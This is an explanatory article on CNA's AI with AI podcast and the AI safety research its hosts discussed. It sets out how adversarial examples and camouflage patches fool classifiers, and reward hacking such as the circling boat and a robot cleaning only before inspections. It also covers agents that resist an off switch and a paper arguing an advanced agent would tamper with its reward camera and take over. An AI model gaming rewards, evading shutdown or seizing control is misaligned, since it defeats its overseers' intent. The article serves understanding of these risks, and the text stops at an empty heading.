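# David Broyles and the AI with AI podcast on AI safety research and language models

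## The podcast, its hosts and its defense audience

*AI with AI* was a CNA podcast about artificial intelligence and its military implications that ran from autumn 2017 to February 2023. Its hosts, Andy Ilachinski, a physicist, and David Broyles, a chemist by training, were analysts at CNA, a nonprofit research organization in Arlington, Virginia, that advises the US Navy and Marine Corps. In a typical episode, they discussed recent AI news and research papers and explained what each might mean for the armed forces. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, the language models GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and much research into how machine learning fails all appeared during the podcast's run. The show is therefore a fair guide to what a defense audience could hear about AI safety in the field's early years.

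### CNA and the people it advises

CNA consists of the Institute for Public Research, which works on civilian matters such as policing and emergency response, and the Center for Naval Analyses, which works for the Navy, the Marine Corps and other parts of the Department of Defense. According to CNA, the naval half began in 1942 as a group of civilian scientists who helped the Navy deal with German submarines. Today it is a federally funded research and development center, which means it serves a government sponsor under long-term contracts. Such centers may not bid for other federal work or make products that the government uses. In return, they get access to government data that ordinary contractors do not.

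CNA's core discipline is operations research. As CNA explains it, an operations researcher measures how crews use an aircraft carrier and helps them use it better, rather than trying to engineer a better carrier. CNA employs more than 500 analysts and places some of them inside military commands around the world. People trained in operations research tend to care more about whether a crew could depend on a new technique than about how impressive it is.

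During the podcast's run, CNA made AI a subject of its own and created a Center for Autonomy and AI to help the armed forces adopt the technology. CNA's web page *Our Mission* listed both hosts among the center's staff. In 2019 the Chief of Naval Operations wanted a single AI framework for the Navy and Marines. When the drafting team fell behind, CNA wrote the first draft, according to *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2019), a quick-response analysis whose findings CNA describes as subject to change. Two years later CNA issued a short primer for Marine leaders, *AI Considerations for the Marine Corps*. Anyone could download the podcast, but its natural listeners were officers and officials facing such decisions about AI.

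### The hosts

Broyles came to AI from military field work. He has a doctorate in chemistry from Cornell University, and an older CNA staff page lists naval mines and improvised explosive devices among his subjects. He represented CNA at the Navy's mine and anti-submarine warfare command and at its expeditionary combat command, and he was the main CNA analyst for the admiral in charge of US Fleet Forces Command. In Baghdad he analyzed electronic warfare for the Navy and Army, and in Afghanistan he studied Marine Corps operations. In 2017 he and Brody Blankenship wrote a CNA report that argued for a greater role for special operations forces in competition between states. Makers of mines and roadside bombs keep changing them to defeat detectors, so Broyles had spent years on a version of a problem that machine learning researchers would soon face.

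His current CNA biography, *David Broyles, Ph.D*, lists his specialties as cyber operations, AI and autonomy, special operations and information warfighting. In it, CNA also credits him with a framework for prioritizing the application of AI within the military services but does not give the framework's criteria. (The Navy framework of 2019 is a different document.) By December 2021 he directed CNA's Special Activities and Intelligence Program. In that post he approved a report on the risks that the Department of Defense should weigh before developing or deploying autonomous systems (CNA, 2021).

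Ilachinski had the longer history with the technology. He holds a doctorate in theoretical physics, built two of the earliest agent-based models of land warfare (simulations in which many simple simulated fighters interact), and made a neural-network tool for the Navy's electronic warfare community in the early 1990s, according to CNA's *Andrew Ilachinski, Ph.D*. In October 2017 he told the trade publication Breaking Defense that AI would affect human culture more than anything in history, within his lifetime or that of his children, and CNA reproduced the remark on its website.

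### What an episode contained

In the opening episode, *Welcome to AI with AI*, Ilachinski gave an overview of his report *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (2017). In an extended summary of the report, CNA (2017) named four gaps facing the Department of Defense: the department underestimated how fundamentally unpredictable autonomous systems are, procurement was slow, there was no agreed conceptual framework for autonomy, and the design of autonomous systems was disconnected from planning for how forces would use them.

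The podcast began around October 2017. CNA's page for the first episode has no date, but in the second, *AlphaGo Zero*, the hosts treated that program as late-breaking news, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had unveiled it on October 18, 2017. CNA dates the third episode November 10. The last episode, *All Good Things*, appeared on February 24, 2023. In its summary on the show's feed, CNA called it "final (for now?)" and said the show had begun six years earlier, though the run was closer to five years and four months. The total number of episodes is harder to establish. The hosts celebrated their 100th, *In the Year 20XX*, during their second season and continued for more than three years afterward.

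CNA released new episodes on Fridays, weekly for most of the run and about every two weeks by the end. The first episode of the second season, *Quickly Followed by DARPA's Counter-Balrog Challenge*, has typical contents and a typical title, which Broyles tried to explain on air. The hosts began with news of a British trial of AI for spotting enemy movements in a city, an ethics certification program, and a contest for underground robots run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They then discussed ways to detect drone swarms and to fool software that recognizes objects in images. They ended with a short story, two books and two lectures on the limits of computation.

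Guests often came from CNA itself. Sam Bendett, its specialist on Russian military AI, appeared many times, first to discuss the Russian defense ministry's plans and later to discuss drones in Ukraine. Larry Lewis, who ran the Center for Autonomy and AI, reported for CNA in October 2018 on a United Nations meeting about lethal autonomous weapons. One outside guest was Sharif Calfee, a Navy captain who had been asking organizations across the service about unmanned systems. He was the guest on two episodes in April 2018 (CNA, 2018).

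The hosts moved quickly between topics. In a June 2022 episode they covered eleven items in 37 minutes, judging by the time stamps in CNA's published summaries. The longest item, on a Google program that generates images from text, took seven minutes, and the shortest took just over one. At that pace, the hosts would have had time to describe only the main result of a thirty-page experimental paper and perhaps one objection.

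For most episodes the written record is even thinner, consisting only of a one-paragraph summary that CNA posted with the recording to list what the hosts discussed. These summaries rarely include opinions. In the June 2022 summary, Broyles "wonders about" the words unmanned and autonomous as labels for a Chinese drone carrier, and a month later the description of a Chinese model supposedly as sophisticated as a human brain includes the aside "not quite, though." A summary is therefore good evidence that listeners heard about a piece of research, but it is a poor guide to what the hosts thought of it. CNA also attached a notice to the show that the views were those of the commentators, so the opinions should not be attributed to CNA.

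In September 2021, CNA re-released an interview in which Kathleen Walch and Ron Schmelzer, hosts of the podcast *AI Today*, asked Broyles and Ilachinski about trends in AI, obstacles to its military adoption and what had surprised them in four years of broadcasting. The published description, CNA's *AI Today*, lists these topics but doesn't include their answers.

### How a neural network learns

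Nearly everything the hosts covered depends on neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, go into a first layer of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the answer, for instance a score of 0.8 for "truck" and 0.2 for "tank."

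At the start the weights are random and the answers worthless. In the most common method, supervised learning, people supply thousands or millions of examples with the right answer attached. A training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output lies from the right answer, and expresses the difference as one number, the error. It then works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

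new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

After many rounds, the error is small. Nobody has written down a rule for recognizing a truck, and nobody can easily read one from the weights.

The engineers then test the network on examples they held back from training, to check that it has done more than memorize. A score of 95 percent is evidence that it has, but the test examples usually come from the same collection as the training material. If every photograph in the collection shows a desert at noon, the score predicts performance only in deserts at noon. This is a problem for a military buyer, because the next war may happen somewhere else and the enemy will influence what the camera sees.

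Reinforcement learning does not use labeled examples. The system acts, observes what happens and receives a reward, which is a number measuring how well it is doing. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, so over many trials the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. AlphaGo Zero, the subject of the second episode, learned Go this way. It started with the rules and no record of human games, and it played against itself, rewarded only for winning. In three days it found strategies that human players had not found in the long history of the game, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017). It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, according to Feldman (2017), in *Google Latest AlphaGo AI Program Crushes Its Predecessor*.

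Go suits this method unusually well. Its rules define victory exactly, so the designers cannot reward the wrong thing by mistake. Practice games require only computing, and the board is the same in training as in a match. A supply convoy has none of these advantages. Its commander wants the cargo delivered, but also wants the trucks intact, the villagers unharmed and the route unpredictable, and would have trouble expressing all of that as one number.

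### Specification, robustness and assurance

In the autumn of 2018 the hosts introduced their listeners to terms for such problems from *Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018), a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind that opened the company's new safety research blog on September 27. Ortega and Maini described technical AI safety as a young field concerned with systems that reliably do what their makers intend, and divided it into specification, robustness and assurance.

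Specification means stating a system's goal so that pursuing it gives the designers what they really want. Ortega and Maini distinguish between what the designers want, the goal they write down (a reward, for example) and the behavior that results. Problems arise when the behavior differs from what the designers want. In an interview with the DeepMind scientist Pushmeet Kohli, 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, gave the example of a routing system that breaks a vase while taking the quickest path between two points. The system still meets its stated goal perfectly, because that goal gives the vase no value. Adding a penalty for broken vases protects vases but not other fragile objects.

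Robustness is the ability to keep working within safe limits when conditions are unusual, when something has altered the input, or when an opponent has chosen it. A delivery vehicle that learned to drive on dry roads and slides into a ditch on the first day of snow lacks robustness, even if its goal is faultless. A practical way to tell robustness failures from specification failures is to compare the reward with what the designers wanted. If the system earns a high reward and the outcome is still bad, the specification is at fault. If the reward was right but the system fails to earn it once conditions change, the problem is robustness. The remedies also differ, since more training on snowy roads won't correct a faulty specification.

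Assurance means that people can understand, monitor and control a system while it is running. Only weeks earlier, the hosts had discussed an example, a network from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that splits a question about an image into smaller tasks and gives each to a separate module. Each module uses a colored heat map to show which part of the image it is using. If an analyst asks about a vehicle and the heat map highlights a shed, the analyst has good reason to ignore the answer. The simplest form of control is an off switch. Even that takes some design in reinforcement learning, because a system that loses reward whenever someone stops it may learn to prevent people from using the switch.

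It is uncertain how much of this reached the audience. In its summary of episode 2.2, *Bots Without Ethics*, CNA described specification as "true intentions," robustness as "safety upon perturbation" and assurance as "understanding and control." The DeepMind post was one item in a crowded news segment, alongside a government report on the poor cybersecurity of American weapons and Google's withdrawal from a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. The hosts then discussed ethics, including a North Carolina State University study in which a professional code of ethics made no apparent difference to software developers' decisions.

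CNA's advice to the services did not cover the three parts equally. The 2021 primer for the Marine Corps lists four technical limitations: brittleness, poor explainability, bias, and vulnerability to manipulation. Brittleness, which Broyles also saw as a weakness of autonomous systems, and vulnerability to manipulation are failures of robustness, while explainability belongs to assurance. The primer attributes bias mainly to unrepresentative data. The list omits the problem of a system that works exactly as built but whose goal was badly specified.

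## Robustness: adversarial examples, rare cases and military trust

A machine learning system can fail because an opponent has altered its input or because its training examples did not include the situation. *AI with AI* covered deliberate attacks from its first season onward. In a 2022 interview, Broyles talked more about rare situations, which he thought were holding back autonomous vehicles.

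### How a tiny change can reverse an answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A linear classifier, which works much like a single unit of a neural network, shows how this can happen. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels' brightness values, plus a constant b:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means "tank" and a negative score means "truck." Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by no more than a small amount, ε. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of that pixel's weight, so the total is:

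largest drop in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the weights are all 0.01 in size, and ε = 0.01. The sizes of the weights add up to 100, so the score drops by 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. A picture that scored +0.6 (a tank) now scores −0.4 (a truck). No pixel has changed by more than one percent of its range, and a person would probably see no difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.01. A model can therefore do well on grainy test images and still fail against an opponent who chooses the changes.

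Many neural networks respond to very small changes in their input in a nearly linear way, even though they are not linear as a whole, and this leaves them open to attack. In the opening episode of the second season, the hosts discussed networks that Luca de Alfaro of the University of California, Santa Cruz, had designed to resist attack by reducing what CNA called their "local linearity."

### Attacks on sound, images and text

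The hosts had come to the subject through audio attacks. CNA's *Countering AI Classifiers, and Introducing Doubt to AI* lists an attack on DeepSpeech, a program that turns speech into text. The attacker adds noise to a recording so that the program transcribes a message the attacker chose. This is more dangerous than an attack that only causes errors, because a reader who would notice a garbled transcript could mistake a false but sensible order for a real one.

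Later in the first season, the hosts discussed a way to mislead image classifiers by changing a single pixel, according to CNA's *Nuclear War and/or Better French Fries*. In the linear example above, turning one pixel from black to white would move the score by only 0.01. A successful one-pixel attack therefore shows that some networks depend heavily on a few inputs, which is a different weakness from the accumulation of many tiny changes. In the same episode, they also covered IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library for researchers who want to protect their networks.

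More examples followed over the next few years. CNA lists MIT's TextFooler, which severely lowers the accuracy of text classifiers by swapping words for near-synonyms, and simple tricks that McAfee researchers used to mislead a camera system used in Teslas. In March 2021 the hosts reported that OpenAI had found an "absurdly simple" way to attack its own image model, by attaching a written word to an object.

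### The MIT experiments

In 2019 the hosts discussed *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019), which argues that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they learn patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as flukes, caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of images with thousands of pixels.

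Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any number computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y × f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the worst permitted small change to every image, and non-robust if it does not. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network will use a non-robust feature, such as a faint texture, as readily as a robust one, such as a pair of ears.

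To test the idea, the MIT team tried to strip the non-robust features out of a set of photographs. They began with a network they had trained to resist attacks. For each photograph, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until the resistant network's last internal layer gave nearly the same values for both. They gave the adjusted image the photograph's label, and it contained mainly the features that the resistant network used. When the team trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way, the networks did well on normal test photographs and kept a good part of their accuracy under attack. The team repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to make the images. Networks trained on that set had good normal accuracy but almost no resistance, so the resistance of the first set of networks came from their training images.

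The team also did the reverse and built training sets in which only non-robust features pointed to the given label. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat." To a person, the resulting images look mislabeled. In one version the team picked the new labels at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

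| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object, so guessing would score about 10 percent. The fixed-rule result is the most informative, despite being the lowest score. A network that had learned visible shapes from that set would label real dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The actual network scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned from the faint alterations, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

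This would also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. The team trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with a design called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that had learned most from those images. Keeping a military model secret therefore gives only partial protection, because an opponent can develop attacks on a similar model.

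This explanation has limits. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information had leaked into the random-label set and could account for a small part of its score. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs," meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights. Cleaning the training data would not necessarily remove them.

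CNA's summary of the episode, *We All Live in a Neuro Subroutine (Side B)*, correctly reported that vulnerability to adversarial examples is not inherently tied to standard training. It did not mention that making a network robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which a military buyer would want to know. A network prevented from using non-robust features loses information that helps it with those inputs. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which a network could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but six years later *Ignition Phase* (2025) still described a drop in normal accuracy as common when engineers train networks to resist attack.

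### Hiding aircraft from software

An attacker in the field can change the object that an enemy's camera captures, but usually cannot edit the image itself. In a study for the Defense Department, RAND considered it impractical to change every pixel that a remote sensor records. In September 2020, the hosts discussed Dutch research on changing the object instead.

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, tested whether a colored patch on an airplane could hide it from software that searches aerial photographs. Most of them worked at TNO, a Dutch research organization, and one worked at the Dutch defense ministry. They digitally inserted the patches into 850 test images and compared each with a patch of random noise, because covering part of a plane with anything makes the plane harder to find. They measured average precision,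 which combines how many planes the software finds with how many false alarms it raises. They counted everything the software found in the unaltered images as correct, so its score without a patch was 100 percent by definition.

The large patch was a fifth as wide and long as the box around the plane. Random noise of that size lowered average precision to 52.3 percent, and the designed pattern lowered it to 5.6 percent. A patch half as wide and long, covering about one percent of the box, gave a clearer result, with average precision at 94.0 percent for noise and 37.8 percent for the designed pattern. Patches beside the plane were much less effective, lowering average precision from 99.0 to 83.3 percent. Less colorful patches were also much less effective.

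CNA's summary called the patches "(large!)", and their size is a practical drawback. On a plane 30 meters across, the smaller patch would be about three meters wide. Adhikari and colleagues had not tried a printed patch on a real aircraft, although they expected it to work. IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a follow-up from a nonprofit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, adds that software can easily spot the patches. The same difficulties remain in 2026. In Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*, a specialist calls adversarial effects "sometimes quite fragile in the real world" because they depend on distance, viewing angle and the type of sensor. Saab has an interest in that conclusion because it sells conventional camouflage, but the Dutch results for patches in different positions are consistent with it.

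### A Chinese competition and an American defense program

In November 2021 the hosts discussed a competition whose report had co-authors from the Army Engineering University of China's People's Liberation Army. The organizers, Chen, Mao and colleagues, allowed visible changes to a picture as long as people could still recognize the object (*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, 2021). About a hundred teams took part. The target models had classified every original test picture correctly, and in the final round five people judged each altered picture for meaning and quality.

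For the second round, the organizers switched to larger, more capable models and gave the teams only seven days. The five teams that finished highest in the competition still caused errors on 76 to 83 percent of the pictures. The army university's seven researchers came fifth overall, with 80 percent in that round. Their result shows that people at a Chinese military university were competent in this kind of attack and willing to say so in public. It is not evidence of a Chinese weapon, because they used everyday photographs and published methods.

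The hosts covered an American defensive effort, DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program. DARPA (2019) illustrated the need for it with an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defenses protected against particular attacks specified in advance, and GARD was supposed to produce more general defenses. In its program description, quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), DARPA called the field "increasingly pessimistic" because defenses might prove much harder to develop than attacks. Defense is difficult because an attacker needs to find only one change that works out of all those a defender has to guard against.

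DARPA (2021) released a testbed, datasets and software from the program that December, and the hosts reported the release the following month. In the same episode, listed in CNA's *Xenadu*, they discussed MIT research on image classifiers that stayed accurate after the researchers grayed out most of the picture. CNA called this "worrisome." The result fits the findings of Ilyas and colleagues, since a classifier that works when the object is hidden is relying on something other than what people look at.

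ClearanceJobs reported that DARPA later handed capabilities from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. So the department now has better tools for testing its models, but it still knows little about how attacks work in combat. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025) describes SABER, a newer DARPA program, and reports that researchers have typically tested attacks in simulations or tightly controlled physical settings. Dust, smoke and movement might make many attacks fail, but nobody has shown that the defenses would work any better in those conditions.

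### Broyles on brittleness and rare cases

Broyles spoke most fully about robustness in an interview with A'ndre Gonawela of BMNT, a company that works on defense innovation. CNA (2022) republished the interview that August with detailed notes. Broyles agreed with earlier speakers in BMNT's series that autonomy was brittle and, within the Defense Department, still in its infancy.

He explained that the situations a vehicle may meet have "fat tails." Most driving consists of a few common situations, but the rare ones are so varied that together they come up often. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual event and each happens once in a million miles. A vehicle will then meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. A training record of a million miles will contain no examples of roughly 370 of the kinds, and only one or two examples of most of the others.

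Broyles's example of a rare case was a plastic bag blowing against an autonomous vehicle. He said that Uber and other companies could not solve the problem by adding huge amounts of driving data, and that simulation had the same limitation. He thought the real solution was general AI, which could adapt to a new situation as a person does, and he admitted that nobody had a good answer in the meantime. Engineers could only reduce the number of rare cases, for instance with roadside sensors that give vehicles more information. In the same interview, he warned that an AI winter might be coming.

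He was probably too pessimistic about civilian vehicles. Waymo has since put driverless taxis into regular service in several American cities, although it chooses where they operate. An army has less choice about where it goes. CNA warned in 2020 that applying AI becomes harder and "far riskier" as problems become messier, and it used military operations as its example.

In war, opponents also look for rare cases on purpose. The hosts ended their final episode, in February 2023, with the story of Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player who had beaten a top AI system 14 games to one with a method that was not especially difficult. If a system can have such a weakness even in Go, a game well suited to machine learning, an armed force should expect its own systems to have some too.

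### Unmanned, autonomous and trusted

Broyles also complained that people confuse unmanned systems with autonomous ones. An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board, but a pilot on the ground may make every decision. An autonomous aircraft makes at least some decisions itself, so its brittleness matters much more. Broyles wanted the Defense Department to start by using more unmanned systems. He said progress had been slow, but he saw the Chief of Naval Operations' decision to include them in plans for the future fleet as a significant step.

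He thought people paid too little attention to the danger of trusting autonomous systems too much, and cited drivers who relied on Tesla's Autopilot and died in crashes. His top priority was to get autonomous systems into the hands of warfighters. He also wanted developers to explain more clearly what a system could do, and to give operators other cues and ways of interacting with it. These recommendations belong together because troops who use a system without knowing its limits may come to trust it until it fails.

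One possible cue is an admission of uncertainty. In the first season, the hosts discussed research on letting an AI answer "I don't know" and pass the decision to someone else, according to CNA's *Super-AI Reveals Answer to Everything*. That would help with many rare cases but perhaps not with attacks. In one of the Dutch test images, the software gave most jets with random patches a confidence of 0.45 to 0.78. With designed patches, nearly all the jets scored between 0.01 and 0.04. Scores that low indicate that the software detected almost no sign of the jets, rather than that it was unsure about them.

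Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, discussed two other conditions for trust, predictability and understandability, on the show in November 2020. CNA's *A.I. in the Sky* also mentions how hard it is to agree on the definitions countries need to discuss military AI. A system is predictable if people can anticipate what it will do, and understandable if they can tell why it does it. A system can be one without the other. A crew may know from experience that a sensor works well at sea without knowing how, and engineers may understand every rule in a program but still not foresee what it will do in a crowded harbor. The MIT experiments suggest that understandability is especially hard to achieve. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that no explanation of a network's decisions can be both accurate and meaningful to a person as long as the network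 relies on patterns that people cannot see.

Broyles also worried about the people who approve new systems. He said very few senior leaders had a good idea of what was going on in the field. Some proposals promised technology that would never work, and the officials who had to approve them might not realize it. He considered a list of key questions for leaders only a "bandaid" and wanted the department to improve its staff's general understanding, without necessarily hiring computer scientists.

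That understanding matters in image analysis, for example. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point notes that algorithms can search more material than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. A person can check the results, but in the arrangement that Adhikari and colleagues describe, the operator sees only what the software has detected. The operator can therefore reject a false alarm but cannot notice a plane that a patch has hidden. To catch it, someone would have to use a different sensor or look through a sample of the images in which the software found nothing.

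## Specification: goals, rewards and tests that miss what was meant

A machine learning system can do exactly what its designers specified without doing what they wanted. In 2016 OpenAI showed this with CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would also finish the race. The program they trained found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove the boat in circles to hit them over and over. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but its average score was about 20 percent higher than that of human players.

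Researchers call this reward gaming, reward hacking or specification gaming. More training would not have helped, because the training program could only compare scores, and the circling boat scored highest. A less capable program might never have found the lagoon and raced properly instead. A bad reward that looks harmless in a weak system can therefore do damage when a more capable system is trained on it.

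Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology began its AI safety series for policy readers with robustness and assurance. It turned to specification in December 2021, with Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. By then, the podcast's hosts had told their listeners about a dispute over how much a reward can achieve.

### "Reward is enough"

In June 2021 the hosts presented *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four DeepMind researchers. Silver and colleagues proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. Other researchers had often given each ability, such as language or perception, its own objective. Silver and colleagues suggested that one simple reward in a complicated enough world would produce them all.

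Their example from nature is a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. To do that well, it has to recognize good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. They also give an example from engineering, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi. It learned openings, tactics and when to play safe from wins and losses alone.

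In its summary of the episode *Reward of the Coprophages*, CNA wrote that the paper examines why rewards are enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. That is too strong, since the paper offers only a hypothesis that agents trained with rewards "could" be a solution.

Silver and colleagues remark in passing that they expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, since a squirrel that acted to avoid pain would also need sharp eyes and a good memory. This is the paper's most important point for safety because, if it is right, a system's skill is little evidence that it has the right goal. Their imaginary kitchen robot earns reward for cleanliness, as judged by occasional human inspection. A very able robot could earn that reward by cleaning only before inspections or by keeping the family out of the kitchen.

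### Two rebuttals

A few weeks later the hosts covered two replies, both listed in CNA's *The AI Is Smarter on the Other Side of the FENCE*. Herbert Roitblat argued in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis is circular because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He compared this to a Molière character's explanation that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

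Roitblat also objects that reward can only select among behaviors that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. Mutation and the mixing of genes supply the variety in evolution, and he says designers supply it in AI. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, the possible moves, a method of searching through them and itself as an opponent, so it never had to learn that it was playing a game.

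The charge of circularity is fair to the paper's definitions, but the hypothesis that one reward can replace many separate objectives is still a claim that could turn out to be false. In his point about selection, Roitblat is right about how much AlphaZero's designers contributed. He goes too far if he means that nothing new can come out of the process, because the program found the strategies itself after the designers supplied the legal moves.

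Steven Byrnes's *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) is more useful to an engineer because it describes cases in which a single reward trains the wrong behavior. A young bird has to learn its song and also decide how much time to spend practicing. The reward for singing should rise as the song improves, but the reward for practicing should be higher the worse the bird sounds, so that a bad singer keeps practicing. One signal cannot do both, and Byrnes points to research indicating that the two parts of the bird's brain involved evolved to receive separate signals.

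Byrnes then imagines a man whose whole brain adjusts itself to make bad experiences less likely. While camping, the man hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. This makes him less keen on camping, which is reasonable, but also less likely to open his eyes at that sound or recognize the shape as a spider. Byrnes argues that brains avoid this problem by training perception largely through prediction, separately from the main reward. A ship's missile-warning system could develop the same fault if each alarm lowered its reward during training.

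Byrnes was unsure what the DeepMind researchers meant. Their thesis is trivially true if they counted evolution as a kind of reward maximization, because evolution did produce intelligent people. If they meant learning from a single reward within one lifetime, he thinks it is mostly false for animals and probably wrong for AI.

The language models that came to dominate the field fit Byrnes's view better, since they learn first by predicting text and only later from rewards. Silver has kept to the larger idea. In a 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview, *Is Human Data Enough?*, he argued for moving from an era of human data to one where systems learn from their own experience.

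### The box and the camera

OpenAI's boat went wrong because its reward measured the wrong thing. In September 2022 the hosts discussed a more alarming paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which argued that a sufficiently advanced agent could go wrong even if the measurement were perfect.

Michael Cohen and his co-authors imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is, and is always right. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained that they included the box to assume away the problem of measuring what people want. The number still has to reach the agent by some physical route.

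The agent has to work out from experience what determines its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything it has observed:

- Box hypothesis: reward = the number on the box
- Camera hypothesis: reward = the number the camera sees

The two numbers have always been the same, so past data cannot show which hypothesis is right. But suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent puts a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The reward will be 1, because the software gets the number only from the camera's picture.

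To get from this experiment to a catastrophe, Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its surroundings, so it will think of the camera hypothesis.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding out which hypothesis is right.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the box hypothesis.
4. The experiment is cheap. Holding up a card for a moment costs little under either hypothesis.
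5. With a wide enough range of actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including lasting control of the camera.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win. People would be the weaker one.

Once the agent has confirmed the camera hypothesis, its best plan is to make sure the camera sees a 1 forever. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains that even with a card showing a 1 in front of the camera, more energy can always lower the remaining risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person damages the camera. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of success would still gain by using more power to reach 99.99 percent. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

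CNA's *Keep Watching the AIs!* said that the argument depends on "a series of assumptions" but didn't list them. The third and fifth look the easiest to challenge, because designers might find a way to build in the right bias and can limit what an agent is able to do. Cohen and colleagues review several possible ways to avoid the problem, such as agents that consider only the near future, avoid risk or imitate people, and explain their concerns about each.

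### Does a trained agent want reward?

The strongest reply disputes that a trained agent pursues reward at all, an idea more basic than any of the six assumptions. It comes from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which appeared earlier that summer and was not written about the box. Turner points out that common training methods use reward only to adjust the network, strengthening the behavior that preceded the reward. To avoid the word's pleasant associations, he suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater."

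Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the network was doing at the time, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, since its training never strengthened any interest in it. Pressing the button would also train the robot to care about buttons, and less trash would end up in the can.

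One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for everything that came with the reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about friends, food and children than about how many descendants they have.

The two arguments are partly about different kinds of agent. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that models where its reward comes from and chooses the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to work this way, would take over its reward. His essay concerns methods that adjust behavior directly, and he doubts that real systems will resemble AIXI. The main question is therefore which kind of agent engineers will build, and whether enough training turns one kind into the other.

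Turner also admitted in 2022 that he had not analyzed agents that begin as language models. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, because a language model is trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could strengthen ideas learned from that text. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward an agent's main goal.

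### Equal scores, different behavior

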